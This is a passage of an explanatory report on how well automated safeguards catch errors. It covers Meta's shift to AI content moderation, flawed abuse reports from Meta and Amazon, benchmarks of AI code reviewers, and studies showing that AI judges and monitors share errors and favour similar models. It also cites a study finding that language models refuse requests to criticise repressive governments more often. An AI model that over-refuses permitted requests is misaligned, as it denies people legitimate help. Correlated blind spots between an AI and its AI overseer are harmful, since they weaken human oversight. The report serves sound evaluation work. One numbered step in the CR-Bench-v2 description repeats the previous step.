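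In March 2026 Meta announced that it would start using AI to help measure prevalence. This could allow much larger samples and better coverage of small languages. But if the AI that labels the sample misses the same kinds of violating content as the AI that moderates the platform, measured prevalence will be too low. Human reviewers would need to label part of the sample independently to detect this error.

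Facebook also publishes the number of posts it removes, but that number can rise for several reasons. In the second quarter of 2021, removals of suicide and self-injury content rose from 5.1 million to 16.8 million because a technical fix let the company go back and catch posts it had missed. A reader who saw only the totals might have thought that such posts had suddenly become more common.

### Wrongful removals in Arabic

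The disclosures also covered posts that were wrongly flagged. An Associated Press story, published as MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), reports that 77% of the Arabic posts Facebook flagged as terrorist content were flagged in error, which means a precision of 23%. The story attributes these errors to human moderators, while York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, blame the company's algorithms for wrongly identifying terrorist content. Because the sources disagree about the cause, the figure is weak evidence about software alone.

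Other evidence suggests that Facebook's Arabic moderation as a whole also removed many posts wrongly. Arab News' *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports that Facebook found it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that users appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they think the company made a mistake, so the error rate for all takedowns may have been lower. Researchers later examined almost 450 deleted Arabic posts about the 2021 violence in Israel and Palestine and judged that more than half should have stayed up, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Walid Magdy finds that deleted Facebook posts on Middle East conflict* (2025).

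The same Associated Press story describes hate speech and terrorist content spreading in Arabic because Facebook had too few moderators who understood its dialects. Changing the threshold would have reduced one problem by making the other worse. To reduce both, Facebook needed a monitor that judged Arabic posts more accurately.

### What Meta has published since

In January 2025 Meta announced changes to allow more speech and reduce mistaken removals. That December, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first worldwide figures for precision, which were over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. It gave no matching figure for recall.

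Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That figure sounds small partly because Meta removes less than 1% of posts. With hundreds of billions of posts in the quarter, 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of posts.

Meta also still uses the proactive rate. In its March 2026 report, Meta said it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, "92% of which we took down before anyone reported them". As in 2021, the percentage leaves out any ads that Meta never caught. Better estimates of misses would be especially useful now, because Meta is replacing many of its human reviewers with AI.

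### What the EU requires

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and the "possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these figures down by the EU's official languages. This breakdown could expose poor moderation in Maltese or Estonian, but it doesn't cover Arabic or the languages of Afghanistan.

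The error rate is as loosely defined as the accuracy indicators, so a platform could report only the share of automated removals that it later reversed. In the example of 10,000 hateful posts, that figure would cover the 400 removals and leave out the 9,600 posts the system missed.

The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check whether the company is meeting its duties under the Act, which don't include publishing recall. They still have a reason to ask about recall, because these platforms must assess and reduce the risk that illegal content spreads through their services. But a clean audit of the published error rates wouldn't show that a platform catches most illegal posts.

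Meta's report on Facebook for the first half of 2025, Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), contains detailed counts of removals in the EU:

| Type of content | Removed | Removed automatically | Automatic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 10,881,509 | 99% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 453,083 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 199,250 | 15% |
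| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 75,997 | 11% |
| All types, including others | 23,800,120 | 19,339,681 | 81% |

The automatic share counts only removals that software carried out, whereas the proactive rate also includes posts that software found and a person then removed. Excluding spam would lower the automatic share from 81% to 66%. None of these columns includes violating posts that stayed up.

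The report is also relevant to Facebook's 2021 argument that removals are only part of its work because Facebook also reduces the reach of doubtful posts. In these six months, Facebook demoted 48,115 items for hateful conduct in the EU, about one for every 19 it removed. This is weak evidence about 2021, because Facebook's policies had changed by 2025 and the count may leave out subtler effects of ranking. But it suggests that demotion added little to the number of hateful posts Facebook acted on in 2025.

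Some known misses appear in the figures for notices, which are formal complaints that a post is illegal. About 127,000 notices from users led Facebook to remove or restrict content during the period, including for copyright and defamation. The Act also gives priority to trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators have recognised for their expertise. They sent 79 notices about hate speech, of which 60 (76%) led to a removal. A further 339 notices, which Meta could not assign to either Facebook or Instagram, led to no removals.

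These are posts that Facebook's systems had left up until someone complained, so they prove that misses exist but not how common they are.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body certified under the Act, for example when a platform rejects their complaint about content it missed. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes that include ones about potentially violating content that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes of all kinds in the year to March 2026. Davies (2026) reports that it concluded platforms were systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech policies. Like the notices, these disputes don't provide a miss rate.

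The Act's rules on access to data could eventually provide one. Since October 2025, researchers approved by national regulators have been able to request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study risks to the public. A research team that obtained a random sample of views could label the content and compare the result with the company's prevalence figure. If the team also obtained records of removed posts and their view counts, it could estimate recall.

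## Meta in 2026: AI systems take over from human reviewers

Facebook's own employees estimated that it removed less than 5% of hate speech. In 2026 its parent company, Meta, handed much of its content review to AI and cut thousands of jobs, including some on teams that handle harmful content. Meta says the new systems make fewer mistakes than people and find more violations, but it has published little that would let anyone check these claims.

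### The plan and the cuts

In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It would introduce each system only after that system had consistently done better than existing methods. Until then, Meta had paid companies such as Accenture to supply moderators, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The new tools use large language models. People would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

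The post gave some results from early tests:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Scams that steal login details | Found 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught |
| Accounts impersonating celebrities | User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% |
| Adult sexual solicitation | Found twice as much as review teams, with a mistake rate over 60% lower |
| Ads with scams and other serious violations | Views fell by 7% |

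Meta had good reason to want these systems. If the AI found twice as much solicitation as the review teams, the teams caught at most half of it. Meta also describes an account takeover in which someone logged in from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless to a human reviewer, but the AI detected the takeover from the combination, much as a bank's weekly rule catches cash deposits that look ordinary one at a time.

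*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, from The Decoder, describes a Financial Times investigation that month, which found that Meta planned to send more than 90% of review requests for some types of content to language models by the end of the year. One insider said the models still removed harmless posts or quietly limited their reach, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast change. The newspaper expected the shift to save billions a year. Meta disputed that cost was the motive and cited quality instead.

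In the spring, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to other work, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that those who lost their jobs included members of integrity teams, which deal with abuse and harmful content.

Meta had considered going much further. In August Reuters described Project OT, a plan to have AI agents do much of the staff's daily work and to shrink many teams by as much as 60%. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Meta dropped the most aggressive part when the technology fell short of expectations. Meta also dropped a second wave of layoffs after a backlash from employees, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. The plan covered the whole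 company, so its failure is only indirect evidence about moderation, but it suggests that Meta's managers planned cuts before they knew whether AI could do the work.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that some teams had lost half their staff, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and discovered that they no longer existed. The employees also said that the AI handled nuance poorly, particularly in languages other than English, that it often removed posts it should have left alone, and that users found it harder than before to get such mistakes corrected.

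These are the views of a few unnamed people, and employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may judge the replacement harshly. But they could see mistakes that outsiders could not.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" could mean

Meta replied that "on average these systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" and find 10% more actual violations. It said the figures came from its latest tests, though it had given the Financial Times the same ones in June. Around that time it was telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini model to its own Muse Spark, so it isn't clear which model produced the results.

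Finding 10% more violations is compatible with almost any level of recall. Suppose a test contains 10,000 violating posts:

| Humans find | AI finds | Humans miss | AI misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 550 | 9,500 | 9,450 |
| 5,000 | 5,500 | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 100 |

The AI barely reduces the misses in the top row and nearly eliminates them in the bottom row. Meta could show which row is closest to the truth by publishing the number of violating posts in the test.

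The figure for mistakes is also incomplete. If it is a rate, the total number of mistakes may still rise, because AI can review more posts than people can. Suppose human reviewers remove 10,000 posts a day and 1,000 of those removals are wrong. If an AI system's mistake rate were 13% lower, 8.7% of its removals would be wrong. At 20,000 removals a day, that would be 1,740 wrongful removals.

To check the figures, readers would also need to know how Meta chose the posts. A random sample of what people see on Facebook would be the best way to measure missed violations, but at the 0.05% prevalence that Facebook reported for hate speech in 2021, finding 10,000 hateful examples would mean labelling about 20 million views. Meta may well have used posts that users had reported or software had flagged. Such a test could show that AI is better than people at judging those posts, but it would leave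 out violations that neither users nor software had noticed.

Then someone has to decide the right answer for each post. Meta can't have relied on the ordinary reviewers' decisions, since by that standard the reviewers would have made no mistakes. Perhaps more senior staff checked each post again. The Decoder reports that the models learned from reviewers' past decisions, so if reviewers never recognised a new slur, the models may not recognise it. If the senior staff don't know the slur either, the test will count everyone's decision as correct. In *Bending the Rules*, Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that there is a critical gap between platforms' written rules and the way AI enforces them. A model could therefore match past decisions well but follow the written rules less closely.

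### What an average can hide

An improvement on average can conceal a large decline for a small group. Suppose humans find half of the 10,000 violating posts in every language, and the AI finds 10% more in total:

| | Violating posts | Humans find | AI finds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large languages | 9,500 | 4,750 | 5,400 | +14% |
| Small languages | 500 | 250 | 100 | −60% |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,500 | +10% |

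Meta's statement would be true even though speakers of the small languages would have lost most of their protection, so the employees' complaint and the company's reply may both be right.

The same can happen across types of content. In its March post, Meta said that one system found twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did. If solicitation made up a tenth of everything the reviewers found, doubling it would raise the total by 10% without any improvement elsewhere. The two figures may come from different tests, but a breakdown by type of content would show whether detection also improved for other types.

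Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. This could greatly help people whose languages Meta didn't cover before. But a system can process a language without judging posts in it accurately, and testing its accuracy takes many examples. If Meta spread 10,000 violating posts evenly over 80 languages, each would have 125. The margin of error on recall in any one language would be about nine percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 45% could easily go unnoticed.

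### Who can see which failure

A person whose post disappears usually notices at once. On 17 October 2026, the day of the No Kings protests in the United States, the organisers' Instagram account went offline. Users suspected political censorship, but Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone said the same day that the restriction was a mistake. He explained a day later that an AI tool had been reading Instagram profiles and posts through the account in intense bursts, which Meta's network security systems mistook for an automated attack (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*). The error came from those systems rather than from a language model judging posts, but it shows how quickly a wrongful removal can be noticed when the account is prominent.

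A harmful post that stays up has no such advocate, but the person it targets may notice it, as may researchers who go looking. For example, in a comment to Meta's Oversight Board, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that tracks antisemitism online, describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption combined "6 million" with a juice box emoji. The code works because "juice" sounds like "Jews", so a model that examined only the literal words would miss it.

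| Who | Wrongly removed posts | Harmful posts left up |
|---|---|---|
| The author | Notices and can appeal | Has no reason to complain |
| The target | Rarely affected | Notices if the post reaches them |
| Outside researchers | Can check only posts they saved or obtained | Can search public posts, but not private ones |
| Company reviewers | See both the post and the decision | See harmful posts that reach their queue |

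Of the people in the table, only reviewers regularly see both kinds of error. They see only the posts that reach their queue, but they can compare thousands of decisions and notice, for example, that the software keeps passing a particular slur. When they leave, the company loses these observations. Those who remain may also lose practice in judging difficult cases.

A miss may go uncorrected even after someone notices it. Futurism found AI-generated videos of child abuse that remained on Meta's platforms after users had reported them. In those cases, the safeguard failed after Meta had received the reports.

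### What appeals measure

Appeals are useful because users often have context that the software lacks. A user can explain that a post was a joke between friends or a quotation from someone else. If Meta restores the post, it has found a false alarm without having to search for it.

The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of the number of false alarms. Suppose AI removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. Users appeal 3,000 of the wrongful removals and 2,000 of the correct ones. Meta restores 2,500 posts, all of them wrongly removed. It could then report that it reversed 50% of the decisions users appealed, or 2.5% of all removals, although 10% of all removals were wrong.

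If appealing becomes harder and only half as many people do it, the second figure falls to about 1.25% with no change in the quality of the decisions. So if users now struggle to get mistakes fixed, as the employees said, Meta's data may understate its errors. The reversal rate will also drop if an AI system decides the appeals and makes the same errors as the system that removed the posts, because it will reject good appeals. Meta has said that people will keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts, but its March post contains no similar commitment for individual posts.

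These figures would be the same if the software had left up a million more harmful posts, so a company that adjusts its system mainly in response to appeals will get few reasons to remove more posts.

Users who report a post can sometimes challenge a decision to leave it up. The Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* concerns a deepfake of a British local politician that Meta had left on Facebook. The Board, which reviews a small number of Meta's decisions, found that the video contained hate speech against refugees and overturned the decision to leave it up.

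Many platforms made a similar change at the start of the pandemic in 2020, when, as York and McSherry recall, they rapidly adopted automated moderation. YouTube had fewer reviewers able to work, so it let software remove more videos without a human check. Removals rose sharply, and so did the share of appeals that creators won. These increases were good evidence that the software was removing too many videos, but they didn't show how many it was failing to catch.

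### Child-abuse reports that police could not use

Some moderation systems send alerts to people outside the company. US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. In February 2026, officers who investigate these crimes told a court in New Mexico that most alerts from Meta's platforms lacked essential evidence or had other faults, according to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*.

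NCMEC made a similar complaint in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* summarises the findings on eight companies. Meta sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025. NCMEC found problems with consistency and quality in nearly 1.2 million reports about trafficking and the online enticement of children, and the police could not pursue many of them. Other reports were duplicates or showed violence unconnected with child abuse. Police closed about 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports for lack of information, according to The Washington Times (2026), though these percentages may apply to only some of the reports.

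Meta (2026) replied to Grassley in May. It objected to NCMEC's description of its work but accepted several of the faults:

| Problem | Meta's explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A surge of duplicates in mid-2025 | It had expanded its scanning of Instagram | Changes to how it reports conversations |
| Gore unrelated to child abuse | A fault in how software bundled files | A first fix in December 2025, then further checks |
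| Users who claimed to be adults reported as likely children | Reports did not explain why Meta doubted the stated age | More of the conversation, and a label marking the discrepancy |
| Too many low-priority reports | A new law had widened reporting, and NCMEC had a coding error | Correcting the error cut the reports reaching investigators, other than those of abuse images, by about 45% |

NCMEC blamed the age problem on false positives from Meta's classifier, while Meta blamed poor explanations. Nobody can tell how often the classifier was wrong without knowing the users' ages. Either way, investigators couldn't persuade a judge to order the release of records and had little time to visit every child who might be at risk.

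Amazon's AI division is a more extreme case. It sent about 1.1 million reports in 2025, and police could not act on any of them because the reports didn't identify a suspect or a location. People at Amazon later reviewed the reports and found that 99.6% were false alarms and 4,376 showed real abuse material, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The reports contained too little information for the recipients to discover that most were false alarms.

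Amazon's reports also distorted a national statistic. NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI, and almost three-quarters of them came from Amazon. That total is a poor measure of AI-related abuse because it consists mostly of Amazon's false alarms.

Recipients of a system's reports can usually judge only what it sends them, so they learn about its precision but not its recall. NCMEC also receives reports from the public, and it noticed that the games platform Roblox had submitted very few reports of sadistic exploitation compared with the number the public submitted about the platform. Because the public's reports did not depend on Roblox's own monitoring, the difference is evidence that the monitoring missed cases.

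If public reports could be matched to the platform's own reports case by case, they could be used to estimate the platform's recall, the share of cases it detects. If the public reports 1,000 cases on a platform and the platform has independently reported 100 of them, its recall is about 10%. This estimate holds only if the platform is as likely to detect cases the public reports as cases the public doesn't report. True recall could be lower because of abuse in private messages, which few outsiders see.

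By August, NCMEC had told Grassley that all eight companies had "significantly" improved their reporting. Amazon had introduced human review of material found on the public web before reporting it. Many of the faults dated from 2025 or earlier, and NCMEC had already raised some of them with the companies. When NCMEC complained to TikTok about irrelevant reports, the company reportedly said it had higher priorities and could not say when it would fix the problem. The organizations that receive reports may know a great deal about a failing safeguard, but they often need someone with more power to make the company listen.

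### What the Oversight Board could check

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, has examined automated moderation for years. Oversight Board (2024) described how automated systems misapply rules because they fail to understand context. The Board's co-chairs responded to Meta's announcement within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little online text. They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

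A breakdown like that would largely answer the questions about Meta's averages, and the Oversight Board's own research shows why it is needed. In July the Board published its first evaluation of language models, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, which tested models from five companies on requests to criticise governments. The models refused more than twice as often when the request concerned a repressive government, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (2026). A single refusal rate for all countries would have hidden this difference, although the study covered what models write rather than how they moderate.

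In October the Oversight Board began a project on moderation itself, which it describes in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will use what it learned in a report for the whole industry. It asked the public how LLMs compare with older software and human reviewers, how well they handle languages with little data, and how to test and audit them.

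The Board may therefore be able to see evidence that other outsiders can't. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that the Board depends on Meta for funding. Confidential access can also limit what it publishes, and its work usually starts with cases that someone has appealed. To test Meta's claim properly, the Board would need a random sample that includes posts nobody flagged, labeled by people who know the languages and haven't seen the AI's decisions. It could then publish both kinds of error for each language and the number of posts behind each figure.

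## AI code review and the problem of shared errors

Outsiders still can't tell how many harmful posts Meta's AI systems miss. A code reviewer's misses are easier to count, because faulty software eventually malfunctions. When programmers fix a bug, the project's history records which lines they changed. Researchers can trace those lines back to the change that introduced the bug, then test whether an AI reviewer would have caught the bug.

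### What a code reviewer does

A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which contains the altered lines, a title and a description. One or more colleagues read it, comment on it, and either approve it or ask for corrections. After approval, the programmer merges the change into the main code. Finding bugs is only part of a reviewer's job. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that most of the issues reviewers raise concern maintainability, or how easy the code is to understand and change later.

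An AI reviewer receives the same pull request, usually with access to the rest of the project's code. In tests by Yang and colleagues, AI models spent about three-quarters of their steps reading and searching files and only 8% running code. The model then lists its findings, with the most serious first. A team can treat these as advice or let the AI approve and block changes. The "lights-off" factory of the title is the extreme case, in which AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision.

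### An early test of Copilot

Copilot is the AI assistant of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Its code review feature was still in public preview in early 2025. In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested the feature by submitting seven collections of code, with hundreds of documented security flaws in total, as pull requests. Copilot made fewer than 20 comments in all, mostly about spelling and minor style issues, and identified none of the critical flaws.

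| Code | Files reviewed | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Wireshark, a network analysis program | 878 of 898 | None |
| WebGoat, a training site for web security | 1,011 of 1,019 | One, about a typing error |
| Allsafe, a mobile app | 117 of 123 | Four, none about a vulnerability |
| dvws-node, a web service | 46 of 50 | None at first, seven on a second review |

A Copilot review with no comments is weak evidence that the code has no problems. For dvws-node, a second request produced seven comments, some of them relevant to security. A programmer who read that Copilot had reviewed 878 files and had no comments could easily take this as a good sign.

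Copilot's code review skipped the file that controls permissions in the Allsafe app because it did not support that file type. When the researchers asked Copilot's chat feature to look at the same file, it found vulnerabilities. The code review had never checked the file, just as TD Bank's monitoring system had never checked the bank's domestic ACH payments.

The study doesn't give a recall figure, and it included no code without flaws, so it couldn't measure false alarms. The conditions were also unusually hard, because few programmers would submit a thousand files in one pull request. The tool is now nearly two years old.

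### Tests of newer reviewers

A common way to test an AI reviewer is to compare its comments with human reviewers' comments on the same pull requests. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested four systems this way, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and reported that they found only about 40% of the issues human reviewers had raised. The human comments are selective labels because they cover only the issues people noticed, so an AI reviewer gets no credit for finding a bug that people missed.

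Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, started from bugs instead of comments:

1. They took 500 verified bug reports from open-source projects written in Python, together with the code that fixed each bug.
2. They used the project's history to find the pull request that had introduced the faulty lines, and kept only bugs that came from a single pull request.
3. For the remaining bugs, they used the project's history to find the pull request that had introduced the faulty lines, and kept only bugs that came from a single pull request. This left 174.
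4. Nine AI review systems reviewed the original pull requests, and three AI judges decided whether any comment identified the known bug.

The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist, the only commercial product in the test, found 8.1% of them, although the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that evaluated the product by reading its comments would probably be satisfied. Three human experts who labelled a sample of comments often disagreed, so small differences between systems mean little.

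Yang and colleagues ran a larger test with stronger models, using 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. People had caught half of the bugs during review and the other half only after the change was merged. The AI reviewer wasn't told that the change contained a bug, and it succeeded if one of its first five findings described the bug.

| Model | Bugs people caught in review | Bugs people missed in review | Average |
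|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |

Recall rose by about half in the five months between Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026). A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

The researchers also say that people alone catch 50% of these bugs, and that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%. The 50% reflects how the researchers chose the bugs, not the skill of human reviewers. The 82.1% is that 50% plus 64.2% of the other half. The table's columns are more informative, showing that Opus 5 caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed but missed a fifth of those they had caught.

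Even 71.9% may be too optimistic for many companies. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 800 bugs from two very large private code repositories, which the models could not have seen in training, and detection fell by up to 25.5%. In the open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% in the private code. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. This difference explained about a fifth of the decline.

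Across six leading models, 96% of reviews opened the file with the bug, 80% commented on that file, and 56% identified the bug, so most misses happened after the model had opened the right file. Large changes were harder to review than small ones, and bugs were especially hard to spot in changes meant to fix other bugs, perhaps because the reviewer concentrates on whether the fix works.

The test includes only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. If the bugs nobody has found are harder to detect, recall over all bugs is lower than recall on the test.

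### How many findings are false alarms

Every change in these tests contains a known bug, so the tests can't measure how often an AI reviewer flags a correct change. Opus 5 reported about six findings per change, and the researchers checked only whether one of them matched the known bug.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) helps put the other findings in context by measuring how many real bugs AI agents find. It lists 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed in the 18 months after 1 January 2025. AI agents searched the code as it stood on that date. When asked to audit a whole project at once, they found less than 1% of the listed bugs. Dividing each project into small groups of files raised that share roughly tenfold, and the best result was 20.8%.

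As with the police list at Grab, most of the apparent false alarms were correct alerts missing from the record of confirmed cases. No model had more than 8.1% of its findings on the list, which made precision look very low, but a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of a sample of the unlisted findings as real bugs. A person then graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts and agreed with the panel on 93% of those that both considered clear enough to decide. Three of the weaker models produced more errors, with only 64% to 73% of their findings confirmed.

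A real bug is not always worth a programmer's time. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would still be unfixed after ten years. Many of these were narrow errors, such as a wrong comparison, while maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kinds of input.

Developers of AI reviewers have to decide how much the tool should report. *CR-Bench* (2026), the first version of the test by Pereira and colleagues, describes a trade-off between missing critical flaws and producing so many comments that programmers stop using the tool. In the later version, having a model criticise and revise its own review increased both the share of known bugs it found and the share of its comments that were useful.

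### A bug that passed every check at Anthropic

In March 2026 some users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, noticed that it had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic later explained why in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 26 March the company had released a change meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions.

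The change had passed several human and automated code reviews, as well as automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions that staff ran. Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problem at first. The company took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after the release.

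Anthropic credits the users who sent feedback or posted examples that its engineers could reproduce. Their reports had been hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints, partly because two other changes were also making Claude Code worse around that time.

Anthropic then ran its AI reviewer on the faulty change again. Given all the relevant code repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, and the engineers already knew it was there, but the result fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that many misses depend on code outside the change. Anthropic decided to let its reviewer read additional repositories.

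A mistake at the cryptocurrency lending service Moonwell in February 2026 had a more measurable cost. The faulty change listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that Copilot reviewed all four changed files and made four comments, a human reviewer approved the change, and 99.1% of governance votes were in favour. The change caused the system to value a token backed by the cryptocurrency ether at about $1.12, far below its market price. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that users lost 1,096 of these tokens in forced sales and that Moonwell was left with $1.8 million in bad debt. The losses revealed the error that the reviews had missed, but correcting the price required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days.

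### What stronger tools found in PHP

A stronger reviewer can also re-examine code that people approved years ago, much as U.S. Bank's look-back re-examined old transactions. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models. OpenAI said that the security company Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to identify one of them (EconoTimes, *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws*, 2026). *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) ranks the discovery among the most consequential that AI has made in security.

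The PHP flaws had survived for years in code that anyone could read. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that one two-year-old bug had stumped human developers, and that researchers using AI took two weeks to show that attackers could exploit it. The earlier failure was partly one of judgement, because people had come across the bug without establishing how dangerous it was.

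This kind of look-back has an advantage over a bank's because the faulty PHP code was still running, so a repair could prevent future attacks. By the time U.S. Bank filed its late reports, the money had moved. But attackers can search the same public code with similar tools, and a published repair gives them a hint about where to look. Many website operators took their sites offline until they could install the update. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these shutdowns were precautions and don't show that anyone had hacked the sites.

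The discovery shows that earlier review missed at least two serious flaws, but not how many others remain. The new models may also miss some of those.

### When two reviewers miss the same bug

One precaution is to have a second AI model review each change. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss the same bugs. Suppose each misses 30% of bugs. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If they miss exactly the same bugs, 30% still get through.

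*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the second outcome is a particular danger when one model writes the code and a related model reviews it. Without an independent statement of what the code should do, the reviewer can only compare the code with itself. A written description may not be enough, though. In one task from Yang and colleagues' test, the pull request and a comment in the code described the correct behaviour, but the code did something else. Every model accepted the description and approved the faulty line. Running the code on a suitable example could have exposed the difference.

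*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

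Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than the one-third expected from random choice. The 60% therefore includes both errors that come from the models' similar training and errors that come from tempting wrong answers.

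Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, even if their errors are unrelated. Their results therefore match 82% of the time by chance. Similarity is the extra agreement as a share of the most that was possible:

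similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Zero means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure, called CAPA, also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

The researchers then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models might deserve higher marks and also resemble a good judge more closely, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one example, a Qwen model gave a smaller Qwen model 71% and a more accurate Llama model 67%.

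Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models, the more alike their mistakes were. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain most of this trend, even if strong models fail only on the hardest questions, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

These studies used models that are now old, and answering exam questions is different from reviewing code. Later work suggests that models share errors in other tasks too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In the bug-hunting test by Paina and colleagues, all the agents found a similar mix of bugs, which differed from the mix that human maintainers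 fixed.

### Whether a different model helps

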